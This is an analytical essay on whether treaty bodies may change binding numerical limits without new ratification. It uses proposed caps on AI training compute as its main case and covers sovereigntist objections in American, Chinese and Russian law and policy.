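# Letting treaty bodies change binding limits: objections from sovereignty, legitimacy and constitutional law

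## How a treaty limit can change without new ratification

Many treaties set numerical thresholds for what the parties forbid, license or monitor, such as how many whales a fleet may catch or how much of a chemical a factory may make. Because the right number changes with science and technology, some treaties set up a body, such as a conference of the parties, a council or a technical secretariat, that can change a threshold without each state formally accepting the new one. Critics among governments, judges and scholars object that this takes decisions away from states, parliaments and voters. Defenders reply that a treaty on a fast-changing subject fails if its thresholds cannot change. Proposals to cap the computing power that developers may use to train AI models have made this dispute more pressing, because such a cap can become much less meaningful within two years.

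### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state usually joins a treaty in three steps. Its representatives first sign the text. The government then seeks whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree, while in Britain the government lays the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may go ahead if neither house votes against it. Finally, the state ratifies the treaty, which means formally accepting it, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the original. In the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on making, changing and ending treaties, "ratification" means only this international act, although newspapers often use "ratify" for the vote in parliament.

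A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has few obligations under it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the state can end this duty by making clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force for the state, it must perform the treaty in good faith (article 26) and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (article 27).

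These duties ordinarily come from consent because no world legislature exists to impose them. A treaty creates no obligation for an outside state without its consent (article 34). Negotiators at a conference may adopt a treaty's wording by a two-thirds vote, but a state that dislikes the result can stay out.

By default, a change to a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but the treaty can provide otherwise. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement and applies the original rules on consent to the amendment, "except in so far as the treaty may otherwise provide". Under article 40's default rules for treaties with many parties, every party may join the negotiation, and the amendment does not bind a party that declines it. Two versions can then be in force at once, with the old text governing relations between a state that accepted the change and one that did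 not. But article 40 applies these rules "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and article 11 allows states to consent by signature, ratification, the other usual methods or any other means on which the parties agree. Every procedure for changing a limit without ratification relies on these clauses.

### Five procedures

The slowest procedure is an amendment that each state ratifies. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, worked this way. In December 2012 its parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set emission limits for developed countries for 2013 to 2020. It needed 144 acceptances and came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

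When parties change a limit by consensus, the change needs no ratification, but any party can block it by objecting. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to the list of chemicals under the tightest control, and the additions bound all of them from June 2020. The convention allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, but the parties did not need one. Governments lose no power this way, but legislatures do, because a diplomat's decision not to object replaces a parliamentary vote.

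A third group of treaties lets a majority decide but gives the minority an opt-out, a right to reject the change within a set time. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Norway objected before the deadline, so the zero limit never applied to it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, also use an opt-out. An opt-out protects a state from unwanted new duties about as well as a veto would, but the state cannot block the change for others, and it must object in time because silence counts as acceptance. Silence already has this effect under article 20 of the Vienna Convention, where a state that says nothing for twelve months about another state's reservation (a declaration excluding part of a treaty for itself) has normally accepted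 it.

Without an opt-out, a majority can bind the states that voted against a change. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, which allows changes to its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, called adjustments, that bind every party without ratification.

Some treaties go further and let a small body decide for all parties. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member states are elected by the United Nations, controls the lists of substances under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. In December 2020 it removed cannabis from the convention's strictest list by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The decision took effect for more than 180 parties, most of which had no vote. It relaxed a control, but the commission uses the same power to add drugs. A treaty could go further still and let one official, such as the head of a technical secretariat, set a numerical limit.

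### Whether agreeing to a procedure means agreeing to its results

When a state ratifies a treaty that lets a treaty body change binding limits, it gives general consent by agreeing once to the procedure for making changes. Specific consent would mean agreeing to each change. The core dispute is whether general consent is enough to bind a state to changes it has not specifically accepted.

Those who think that ratifying a treaty can count as consent to later changes in its limits point out that the government negotiated the clause allowing those changes, and that the legislature could read it before approving the treaty. The law of treaties also lets states choose how they express consent. States accept unknown outcomes in other settings too. A government that accepts the jurisdiction of an international court must obey judgments against it, and few people say that those judgments bind it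 without its consent.

Opponents argue that treaty bodies are not comparable to courts in this respect, because a court applies a rule that the state has accepted, while a treaty body with power over a limit writes a new one. The legislature that approved the original limit weighed the drawbacks of that limit, but it could not weigh those of limits nobody had yet proposed. This problem grows with time, since after thirty years the voters who live under a new limit may include few who had any say over the clause that allowed it.

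The defenders are right that general consent is enough under international law, provided that the body stays within the powers the clause gives it. That leaves open whether a constitution permits a government to give such consent, and whether citizens have good reason to respect the result. A government with constitutional doubts should settle them before it ratifies, because under article 46 a later claim that its consent broke domestic law succeeds only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

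General consent can justify a new limit more easily when the treaty restricts how far the limit can move. If a clause lets a council move a limit by no more than a factor of ten, the legislature knows the worst case when it votes. If the clause sets no floor, the legislature comes closer to trusting the council blindly. General treaty law offers little help afterwards. Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what the state still has to do. Parties that agree on a procedure for new limits have foreseen new limits, so a state that wants protection against a drastic one needs that protection written into the clause.

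The right to leave also matters because a state that could leave but stays seems to renew its consent, knowing the new limit. The strength of that argument depends on the terms of exit. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, article 56 presumes that parties may not withdraw unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then a state must give twelve months' notice. A state normally can't leave one rule and keep the rest either, because under article 44 withdrawal covers the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Staying is therefore weak evidence of consent when a government would have to give up every benefit of membership to escape a single figure, and would have to comply in the meantime because the figure takes effect in six months and exit takes twelve.

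### What a new limit does inside a country

A treaty binds the state, but national law determines whether it also binds companies and citizens. In the Netherlands and France, a treaty that the state has ratified and published is part of national law, and courts can apply its rules directly if they are precise enough. In Britain and Canada, a treaty does not change domestic law until the legislature passes a statute to implement it. The United States combines the two approaches. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but since *Foster v. Neilson* in 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaty rules, which courts apply without a further statute, from rules that Congress must first enact.

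A numerical limit seems well suited to direct application, because a judge needs no further guidance to tell whether someone has exceeded it. But most countries will want a statute to provide for penalties, licences and inspectors, whatever their theory of treaties.

A treaty body's decision to change a limit can have three effects within a country, depending on its domestic law. Where the treaty rule applies directly, the new limit binds companies on the day it takes effect, without a vote by any national institution. Where a statute repeats the old number, companies may keep following that number at home while their government breaches the treaty. Where a statute forbids whatever exceeds "the limit in force under the treaty", domestic law stays in line with the treaty, but the legislature has consented in advance to limits it has not seen. The dispute over general consent then arises again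 as a question of constitutional law.

### Why AI presses the question

Most proposals for international limits on AI count floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a compute threshold as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. FLOP are countable, and the specialised chips that perform them are expensive and come from few factories. But governments worry about what a model can do, and the number of FLOP needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods.

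In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the computing needed to reach a given capability falls. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, then assumed that capability C depends on training FLOP F by the formula C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with extra computing and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the FLOP needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for the yearly rise in b and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six. At that rate, a result that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about a sixth of that in one year and about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP in two.

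The estimate is uncertain, and for a treaty the differences between plausible values matter more than the central figure. It takes k from only three families of models, all from one developer, and the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50 across them. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central figure rose to nine. An older study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), points to a slower pace. It found that the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months up to 2019.

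| Pace of efficiency gains | FLOP needed after two years for a 10^24 result | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 10^24 | never |
| Doubling every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 3.5 × 10^23 | about 4½ years |
| 6 times a year (central, Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 15 months |
| 9 times a year (most efficient algorithms) | 1.2 × 10^22 | about 13 months |
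| 50 times a year (high end) | 4 × 10^20 | about 7 months |

A quick round of ratification might just keep up with growth at the pace of the 2010s, but it could not keep up with sixfold growth a year. Ratification can also be slow, and the Doha Amendment took eight years to enter into force.

Developers' own figures suggest that the low end of the range is wrong. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, released some of its internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic has changed its advice to regulators accordingly. It called 10^26 a starting point when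 it backed SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The framework containing that recommendation (Anthropic, 2026) also raises the option of a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold might stay useful for longer, though somebody would still have to choose and revise the tests.

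### A limit that falls from 10^24 to 10^23

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. Suppose a treaty adopts this limit, and the treaty body lowers it to 10^23 after the treaty enters into force.

That change lowers the limit, measured in FLOP, by nine-tenths. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and 15 months have passed, the strongest model that anyone may train is still about as capable as on the first day, and a defender can fairly call the decision maintenance. If progress has been slower, or the body acts in the first month, the same decision is a real tightening. The lower limit also brings smaller companies and facilities under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities become harder to find as they shrink, so parties may also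 face more intrusive inspection.

If one party opposes the change, the effect on that state depends on the treaty's rule for changing the limit. If the treaty requires ratification, the state stays at 10^24 FLOP while others move to 10^23. If it requires consensus, everyone stays at 10^24. If it allows opt-outs, the state can exempt itself by objecting in time. If a majority can decide and there is no opt-out, the state must comply or try to leave. The same is true if a council decides, and the state may not have a seat on it. A company in that country planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the spring would then need to ask its lawyers whether the new limit already applies to it or will apply only once the legislature has acted.

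## The sovereigntist position in American politics

Many American conservatives would tell that company's lawyers that a new limit should bind the company only after Congress has acted. Sovereigntists, as their critics named them, hold that only a nation's own institutions may make law for its people. They have argued this in American treaty debates since the 1950s, and it has been government policy since 2025.

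### The Bricker Amendment

In 1951 John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, began a campaign to restrict treaties by amending the Constitution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* traces the campaign to two worries. The first was that presidents were making more and more executive agreements, international agreements that don't need the Senate's two-thirds vote. The second was *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty, although courts had struck down similar laws made without one. Critics concluded that a president and two-thirds of the Senate could use treaties to escape the Constitution's limits. Some also feared that the new human rights treaties would force the United States to end racial segregation.

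Bricker's text of February 1952 would have barred any treaty or executive agreement from giving international organisations powers that the Constitution gives to Congress, the president or the courts. Under that rule, the United States could hardly have joined a treaty whose council can lower a limit on American companies. His version of January 1953 would have stopped international organisations from supervising or controlling citizens' constitutional rights or other essentially domestic matters. The Senate Judiciary Committee dropped that clause before it approved a revised text in June.

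With 63 cosponsors, Bricker seemed to have the two-thirds majority he needed in a Senate of 96. But President Eisenhower opposed him, and firm support for the original amendment shrank to 20 senators, according to Time's *National Affairs*. On 26 February 1954 the Senate voted 50 to 42 against restoring much of the original amendment. A milder substitute by Walter George, a Democrat from Georgia, then received 60 votes to 31, one short of two-thirds. George's text would have voided any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution and required an act of Congress for executive agreements to take effect as domestic law.

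George's text had no clause about international organisations, so the one-vote margin is weak evidence that senators wanted to ban treaty bodies that can change binding limits. It is better evidence that many senators in both parties did not want presidents to make domestic law without Congress. Interest in an amendment faded after the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override the Bill of Rights, which met one of the campaign's main demands.

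### The case for self-government

Jeremy Rabkin, an American scholar of politics and law, set out the sovereigntist theory in *Law Without Nations?* (2005). He argues that constitutional government needs a sovereign state, because somebody must have the authority to settle what the law is, enforce it and answer for it. A legislature, courts and police can do this together under one constitution. An international body can announce a rule, but it relies on national governments to enforce it, so voters who dislike the rule can vote out only politicians who did not make it.

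Sovereigntists distinguish, with good reason, between a treaty council and the unelected officials who already set many limits inside the United States. If a federal agency sets a bad limit on pollution, voters can elect a Congress that repeals it, but even a party that won every seat in Congress could not repeal an international obligation set by a treaty council. It could only persuade other governments to change the limit, leave the treaty or break it.

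John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, builds on this point in *Sovereignty or Submission* (2011). He supports cooperation between sovereign democracies and asks who makes the final decision in any arrangement. His term "Philadelphian sovereignty", named after the city where delegates drafted the US Constitution, means that authority belongs to a people acting through its constitution. On this view, even a wise decision by a foreign council is objectionable, because the people it governs did not choose the council's members and cannot remove them.

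John Bolton, later ambassador to the United Nations and national security adviser, worried more about how commitments grow. In "Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?" (2000) he divided the debate between "Americanists" and "Globalists" and argued that the Globalists were winning issue by issue, through steps that each seemed too small to resist. He objected to campaign groups taking part in international negotiations because it gives those that lost an argument at home a second chance to win it abroad. Bolton relied on selected cases, such as the creation of the International Criminal Court, which cannot show how often international bodies stay within their original powers. But a legislature deciding whether to approve an open-ended clause may reasonably consider the worst outcome as well as the usual one.

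In "The War of Law" (2013), former senator Jon Kyl, former Pentagon official Douglas Feith and Fonte accused some lawyers and officials of treating treaties that the United States had never ratified as binding customary law, the unwritten law that arises from states' practice. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration announced that it would follow, from a sense of legal obligation, an article on the treatment of detainees in a 1977 protocol that the Senate had never approved. They do not oppose treaties that pass through the constitutional process. A limit that a treaty body has changed is hard to judge by their standard, because the Senate has consented to it only in general terms.

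### Spiro's reply

The law professor Peter Spiro popularised the label in "The New Sovereigntists" (2000). He sorted the sovereigntists' case into three claims and rejected each.

The first complaint was that the new international law is vague and intrudes on domestic affairs. Spiro answered that globalisation had already blurred the line between domestic and foreign matters. The vagueness complaint is weak against a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, which is clearer than most statutes. The intrusion complaint is stronger, because inspectors would have to enter private data centres to enforce the limit.

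The sovereigntists' second claim was that international lawmakers are unaccountable and their rules unenforceable. On accountability, Spiro replied that negotiations had become more open and that campaign groups played a growing part in them. This does not answer Rabkin or Bolton, because open meetings show citizens who made a decision but do not let them remove that person, and Bolton regarded the campaign groups as part of the problem. Spiro's reply on enforcement was stronger, since trading partners, investors and customers can punish a country that ignores a rule.

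Third, sovereigntists claimed that the United States has the power, the legal right and even the constitutional duty to stay out of international regimes. Spiro thought that staying out would become too expensive, and that American companies with business abroad would press their government to join. His prediction about government behavior has not held up well, because the United States has since left dozens of international bodies. Leaving may still prove damaging, since some of the harm, such as lost influence over standards, may take years to appear.

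Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had already offered a deeper challenge in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), arguing that few states can still get what they want by acting alone. In their view, sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" in the regimes that govern international life, so a state that stays outside has less control over its future. A country that refuses to join an AI treaty, for instance, keeps full legal authority over its own laboratories but gains no say over laboratories in other countries.

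Sovereigntists reply that this confuses influence with authority. A government may gain influence by joining a regime, but its citizens lose something if they can no longer decide which rules bind them. Both influence and authority are valuable, and a state can give up some of one for the other by joining a treaty. This trade is less attractive to states that can achieve more alone, which helps to explain why the sovereigntist position has been so strong in the United States.

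### From argument to policy

Executive Order 14199, which President Trump signed on 4 February 2025, required the secretary of state to review every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to and every treaty it was party to, and to identify those contrary to American interests. Cogan (2025), in *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations*, reports that over the next months the government voted against routine UN resolutions and announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, as it had already done with the World Health Organization. An American delegate opposed a resolution on an international day of peaceful coexistence because it reaffirmed the UN's non-binding development goals, which he called a programme of "soft global governance" inconsistent with American sovereignty.

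On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered departments to withdraw from 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. They include the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Law Commission, as well as the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The White House memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives no separate reason for any of the withdrawals. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House said in general terms that the bodies undermined American independence, promoted "globalist agendas", cost too much or achieved too little.

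Few of these bodies can impose a binding limit. The climate panel assesses research, and the International Law Commission drafts texts that states may ignore. The list also leaves out several bodies that can change binding rules. It does not mention the Montreal Protocol, although Congress cut voluntary funding for it in 2025 at the administration's request. Cogan notes that the same administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut the main account for dues to international organisations by more than 80 percent, while keeping money for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the International Civil Aviation Organization and international fisheries commissions. The chemical weapons convention has control lists that can be adjusted, and several fisheries commissions set binding catch limits that members can opt out of. So in practice the administration has judged organisations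 more by their subject, cost and usefulness to American security than by their legal power to change limits.

The withdrawals also fit poorly with the sovereigntist argument for legislative control. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, but Trump ordered the withdrawal on his own authority. Cogan adds that the administration withheld dues that Congress had already appropriated. A president who acts this way protects the country from foreign decisions without giving its lawmakers a larger role.

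### What the government has said about AI

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, extended the position to AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on the technology. A day earlier, Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. His administration was therefore willing to help verify compliance with a treaty in another field while opposing an international authority over AI.

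Kratsios (2026) gave fuller reasons in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts were either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out poorer countries. Yet he conceded that no country can be technologically self-sufficient, and urged others to build their "sovereign" AI from American components. The Chayeses also started from interdependence between states, but Kratsios prefers to manage it through commerce and bilateral diplomacy. That leaves a country buying American chips with little say over Washington's export terms.

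Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump took a harder line and told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On the day of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was the only guardrail needed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

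The two governments nonetheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As officials described them, neither arrangement includes a numerical limit or a body that could set one.

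Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen differ on what kind of AI regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. An opponent of globalist regulation might accept national rules or a deal with China, while an opponent of robust regulation would probably reject both. But in both reports he also opposed anything that would control and stifle the technology, so he would resist a cap on training runs under either wording.

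### Objections to a limit and objections to changing it

Some opponents reject any binding limit on AI because they think it would slow innovation or help China. Others could accept a limit that the Senate had approved but would not let a treaty body change it. Asking whether they would accept a treaty with a fixed limit would distinguish the two groups. The table gives the answers that best fit each position, though none of these people was asked about this exact choice.

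| Position | Fixed limit, approved by the Senate | Limit that changes only if the US government agrees | Limit that others can change over US opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricker's text of 1952 | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Kyl, Feith and Fonte | Acceptable in principle | Acceptable if Congress takes part | Rejected |
| Kratsios | Open, if bilateral | Open, if bilateral | Rejected |
| Trump, autumn 2026 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

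A committed sovereigntist can accept a binding limit, as Bolton did in 2002 when he led the American side in negotiating a treaty with Russia. The treaty capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at between 1,700 and 2,200. Either party could withdraw on three months' notice, and no treaty body could change the limits. The Senate approved the treaty 95 to 0.

A treaty between the United States and China could add flexibility to that model. Suppose it set a limit of 10^24 FLOP and created a commission with one delegate from each country, which could lower the limit only if both delegates agreed. No foreign majority could impose a limit on Americans, and voters who disliked a new limit could punish the president whose delegate had accepted it. This would answer most of Rabkin, Bolton and Fonte's objections to international officials.

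It would not satisfy anyone who wants the legislature to decide. The Senate would have approved a limit of 10^24, and a presidential appointee could later agree to 10^23 without asking it. Senators in 1954 feared this kind of executive lawmaking as much as they feared foreign control. The treaty could require the president to notify Congress 60 days before the delegate votes, to give Congress time to object. The delay would be tolerable, since even if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls by only about a quarter in 60 days. Requiring a new statute for each change would give Congress firmer control, but it could bring back the delays the commission was meant to avoid.

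A veto would also let China stop the United States from lowering the limit for both countries, however outdated the limit became. Washington could then accept the old limit or threaten to withdraw, and a short notice period like the one in the 2002 treaty would make that threat more credible. Sovereigntists may think a veto is worth this drawback.

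## Chinese and Russian doctrines of sovereignty

China and Russia have reasons to want a veto over an AI limit that differ from those of Rabkin and Fonte, who defend a people's power to choose and remove its lawmakers. Chinese and Russian officials defend the state against pressure from other states, regardless of how its government came to power. If a limit were lowered, their diplomats would be more likely to ask whether the government had agreed to the change than whether the legislature had, which is what an American critic would ask about Congress.

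### Equality, consent and non-intervention

Chinese officials trace their doctrine to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They cover how two states should treat each other but not how an international body should vote.

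In June 2016 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Sergei Lavrov, signed a fuller statement, *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2016). They said that sovereign equality is crucial to stable relations and that every state has a right to help make, interpret and apply international law "on an equal footing". They condemned interference meant to change another country's legitimate government. They also said that states should settle disputes through means "that they have agreed upon".

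These principles are compatible with a treaty body that can lower a limit, since they do not rule out general consent. The ministers also condemned the "imposition by some States of their will on other States". That phrase could describe an unwelcome majority vote, but the example they gave was unilateral sanctions.

The two governments were more specific about voting in the *Joint Declaration of the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), made in Moscow in May, which called for preserving the "consensus-based nature" of treaties on disarmament, arms control and weapons of mass destruction. If they regard a cap on training compute as arms control, this position implies that a majority should not be able to change it.

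### Russia's constitutional filter

Article 15 of Russia's 1993 constitution gives treaty rules priority over conflicting statutes, and article 79 lets Russia transfer some of its powers to interstate bodies. But the constitution ranks above treaties, and since 2015 Russian judges and lawmakers have used that ranking to block international decisions.

When Russia joined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1998, it promised to obey the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. A group of members of parliament later asked Russia's Constitutional Court whether the country had to carry out judgments that conflicted with its constitution. In Ruling 21-P of July 2015, the judges held that Russia may, as an exception, depart from its obligations when it has no other way to avoid breaching fundamental constitutional principles. They reasoned that Russia had ratified a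 convention compatible with its constitution, so it had never consented to any incompatible meaning the Strasbourg court later gave an article.

The judges relied partly on article 46 of the Vienna Convention, which gives them weak support. It covers breaches of domestic rules on who may conclude treaties, not conflicts that appear years after ratification. Still, their underlying worry is the familiar one about general consent.

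In December 2015, Parliament gave the Constitutional Court an express power to declare such judgments unenforceable. The best-known use of this power concerned Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up over tax claims. In 2014 the Strasbourg court ordered Russia to pay the company's former shareholders about €1.87 billion, partly because Russian courts had punished Yukos after the legal time limit had passed. In January 2017, at the request of the Ministry of Justice, the Constitutional Court held that Russia could not pay, because using public money to compensate the owners of a company that had evaded taxes on a huge scale would violate constitutional principles of equality and fairness. The court had reserved the exception for fundamental principles in its 2015 ruling, eighteen months before it used the exception to block this award of damages.

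Amendments in 2020 put the doctrine into the constitution. Under Article 79, Russia does not enforce decisions of interstate bodies that rest on a treaty interpretation that conflicts with the constitution. Article 125 lets the Constitutional Court decide when this is so, and block foreign and international court rulings and arbitration awards that conflict with Russian public order. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the amendments remain.

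Suppose Russia joined an AI treaty whose council lowered the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Article 79 would cover the council, because it applies to interstate bodies in general. But if the treaty expressly let the council lower the number, Russian judges would struggle to find that the council had interpreted the treaty unconstitutionally. They could do so more easily if the council read its powers broadly, for instance by applying a cap on training models to running them. The government would strongly influence the outcome, since a ministry started the Yukos case and the 2020 amendments let the president propose the dismissal of Constitutional Court judges. Under article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a refusal to comply would still put Russia in breach of the treaty.

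### China's treaty law and its record with courts

In China, the State Council, or cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires the Standing Committee's approval for treaties on subjects such as borders and extradition, and for any that conflict with existing statutes. The State Council can approve many other agreements alone.

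The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified an AI agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The agreement creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. The one-sentence decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), contains no reservation.

Article 31 of China's Law on Foreign Relations (2023) requires the state to take appropriate measures to carry out treaties it has joined, but provides that doing so must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. This could mean that officials should choose the least harmful way to comply or, more harshly, that they may stop complying when a treaty becomes inconvenient. Unlike Russian law, article 31 does not assign the question to a court or set a test, so other parties cannot tell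 in advance which reading China would follow.

China's government can apply a Montreal Protocol adjustment that lowers limits without a new statute or further approval from the Standing Committee. Under the State Council's 2010 regulations on ozone-depleting chemicals, ministries publish the list of controlled substances and allocate yearly quotas. The American complaint that a flexible limit bypasses the legislature therefore has little force in China, where the legislature has already left such details to the executive.

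China has been much warier of international judges. In 1972 the People's Republic disowned the previous government's acceptance of the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, under which other states can bring a case without asking for consent each time. It has never accepted that jurisdiction itself. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which includes compulsory arbitration, but in 2006 it used a clause of the convention to exclude disputes over maritime boundaries and some other subjects.

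The Philippines brought a case anyway in 2013, framing its claims to avoid those exclusions. The arbitrators held that China had consented to their jurisdiction by joining the convention. In July 2016, less than three weeks after Wang and Lavrov signed their declaration, the arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part, maintaining that the dispute was about territory and boundaries, which it had never agreed to arbitrate, and it treats the award as void. A state could similarly claim that a council had exceeded its powers by changing AI limits, so the treaty would need to settle who decides whether it has.

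China has behaved differently at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in 2001. A member that loses a trade dispute there cannot block the ruling alone, because every member would have to agree to reject it. China ended its export quotas in 2015 after losing a case over its export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets.

### Being bound and being outvoted

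*Collective decision making in international governance* distinguishes decisions that need unanimity or consensus from those that a majority can take. When unanimity or consensus is required, a state can be bound by a group's decision without ever losing a vote. The distinction helps to explain which commitments China and Russia have accepted.

| Arrangement | Can others decide against China or Russia? | What the two governments have done |
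|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | No, each has a veto | Both accept its decisions as binding |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, by a special majority, though the parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus | Both belong |
| Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Yes | Both voted against the 2020 cannabis decision, lost and stayed in the convention |
| International Whaling Commission | Yes, with an opt-out | China accepted the zero limit; the Soviet Union objected in time, and Russia has kept the objection |
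| WTO dispute rulings | Yes | Both joined |
| General jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice | Yes, once a state accepts it | Neither accepts it |

Neither government objects to binding decisions as such. China's 2023 law even requires the state to carry out binding Security Council sanctions, and in their 2025 declaration the two governments complained that countries weaken those sanctions by adding their own. (Whether the Council may also make general law for all states is a separate dispute.)

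The risk of being outvoted better explains what China and Russia resist, but not in every field. Both have accepted that risk in trade and drug control, where losing does them relatively little harm. After the cannabis decision, parties to the drugs convention could still keep stricter rules at home. WTO membership brings large commercial benefits, and a member that loses a dispute can keep its policy if it tolerates trade retaliation. The two governments have been far less willing to accept defeat on territory and weapons. Russia, for example, still contests a 2018 vote of 82 to 24 that let the chemical weapons organisation's secretariat identify who had used such weapons.

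So China is most likely to object to being outvoted on something it considers vital, and AI probably qualifies. China's July 2026 position paper for the UN described cybersecurity in the age of AI as a matter of every country's sovereignty, security and development interests (reported in Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*).

### What China has proposed for AI

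Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It asserts that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It supports risk-based testing of AI systems and UN discussions about a new international institution, and calls for standards based on broad consensus. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds thirteen areas of work, from computing infrastructure to safety, with the UN as the main channel. Neither text sets a cap on training or a voting rule for changing such a cap.

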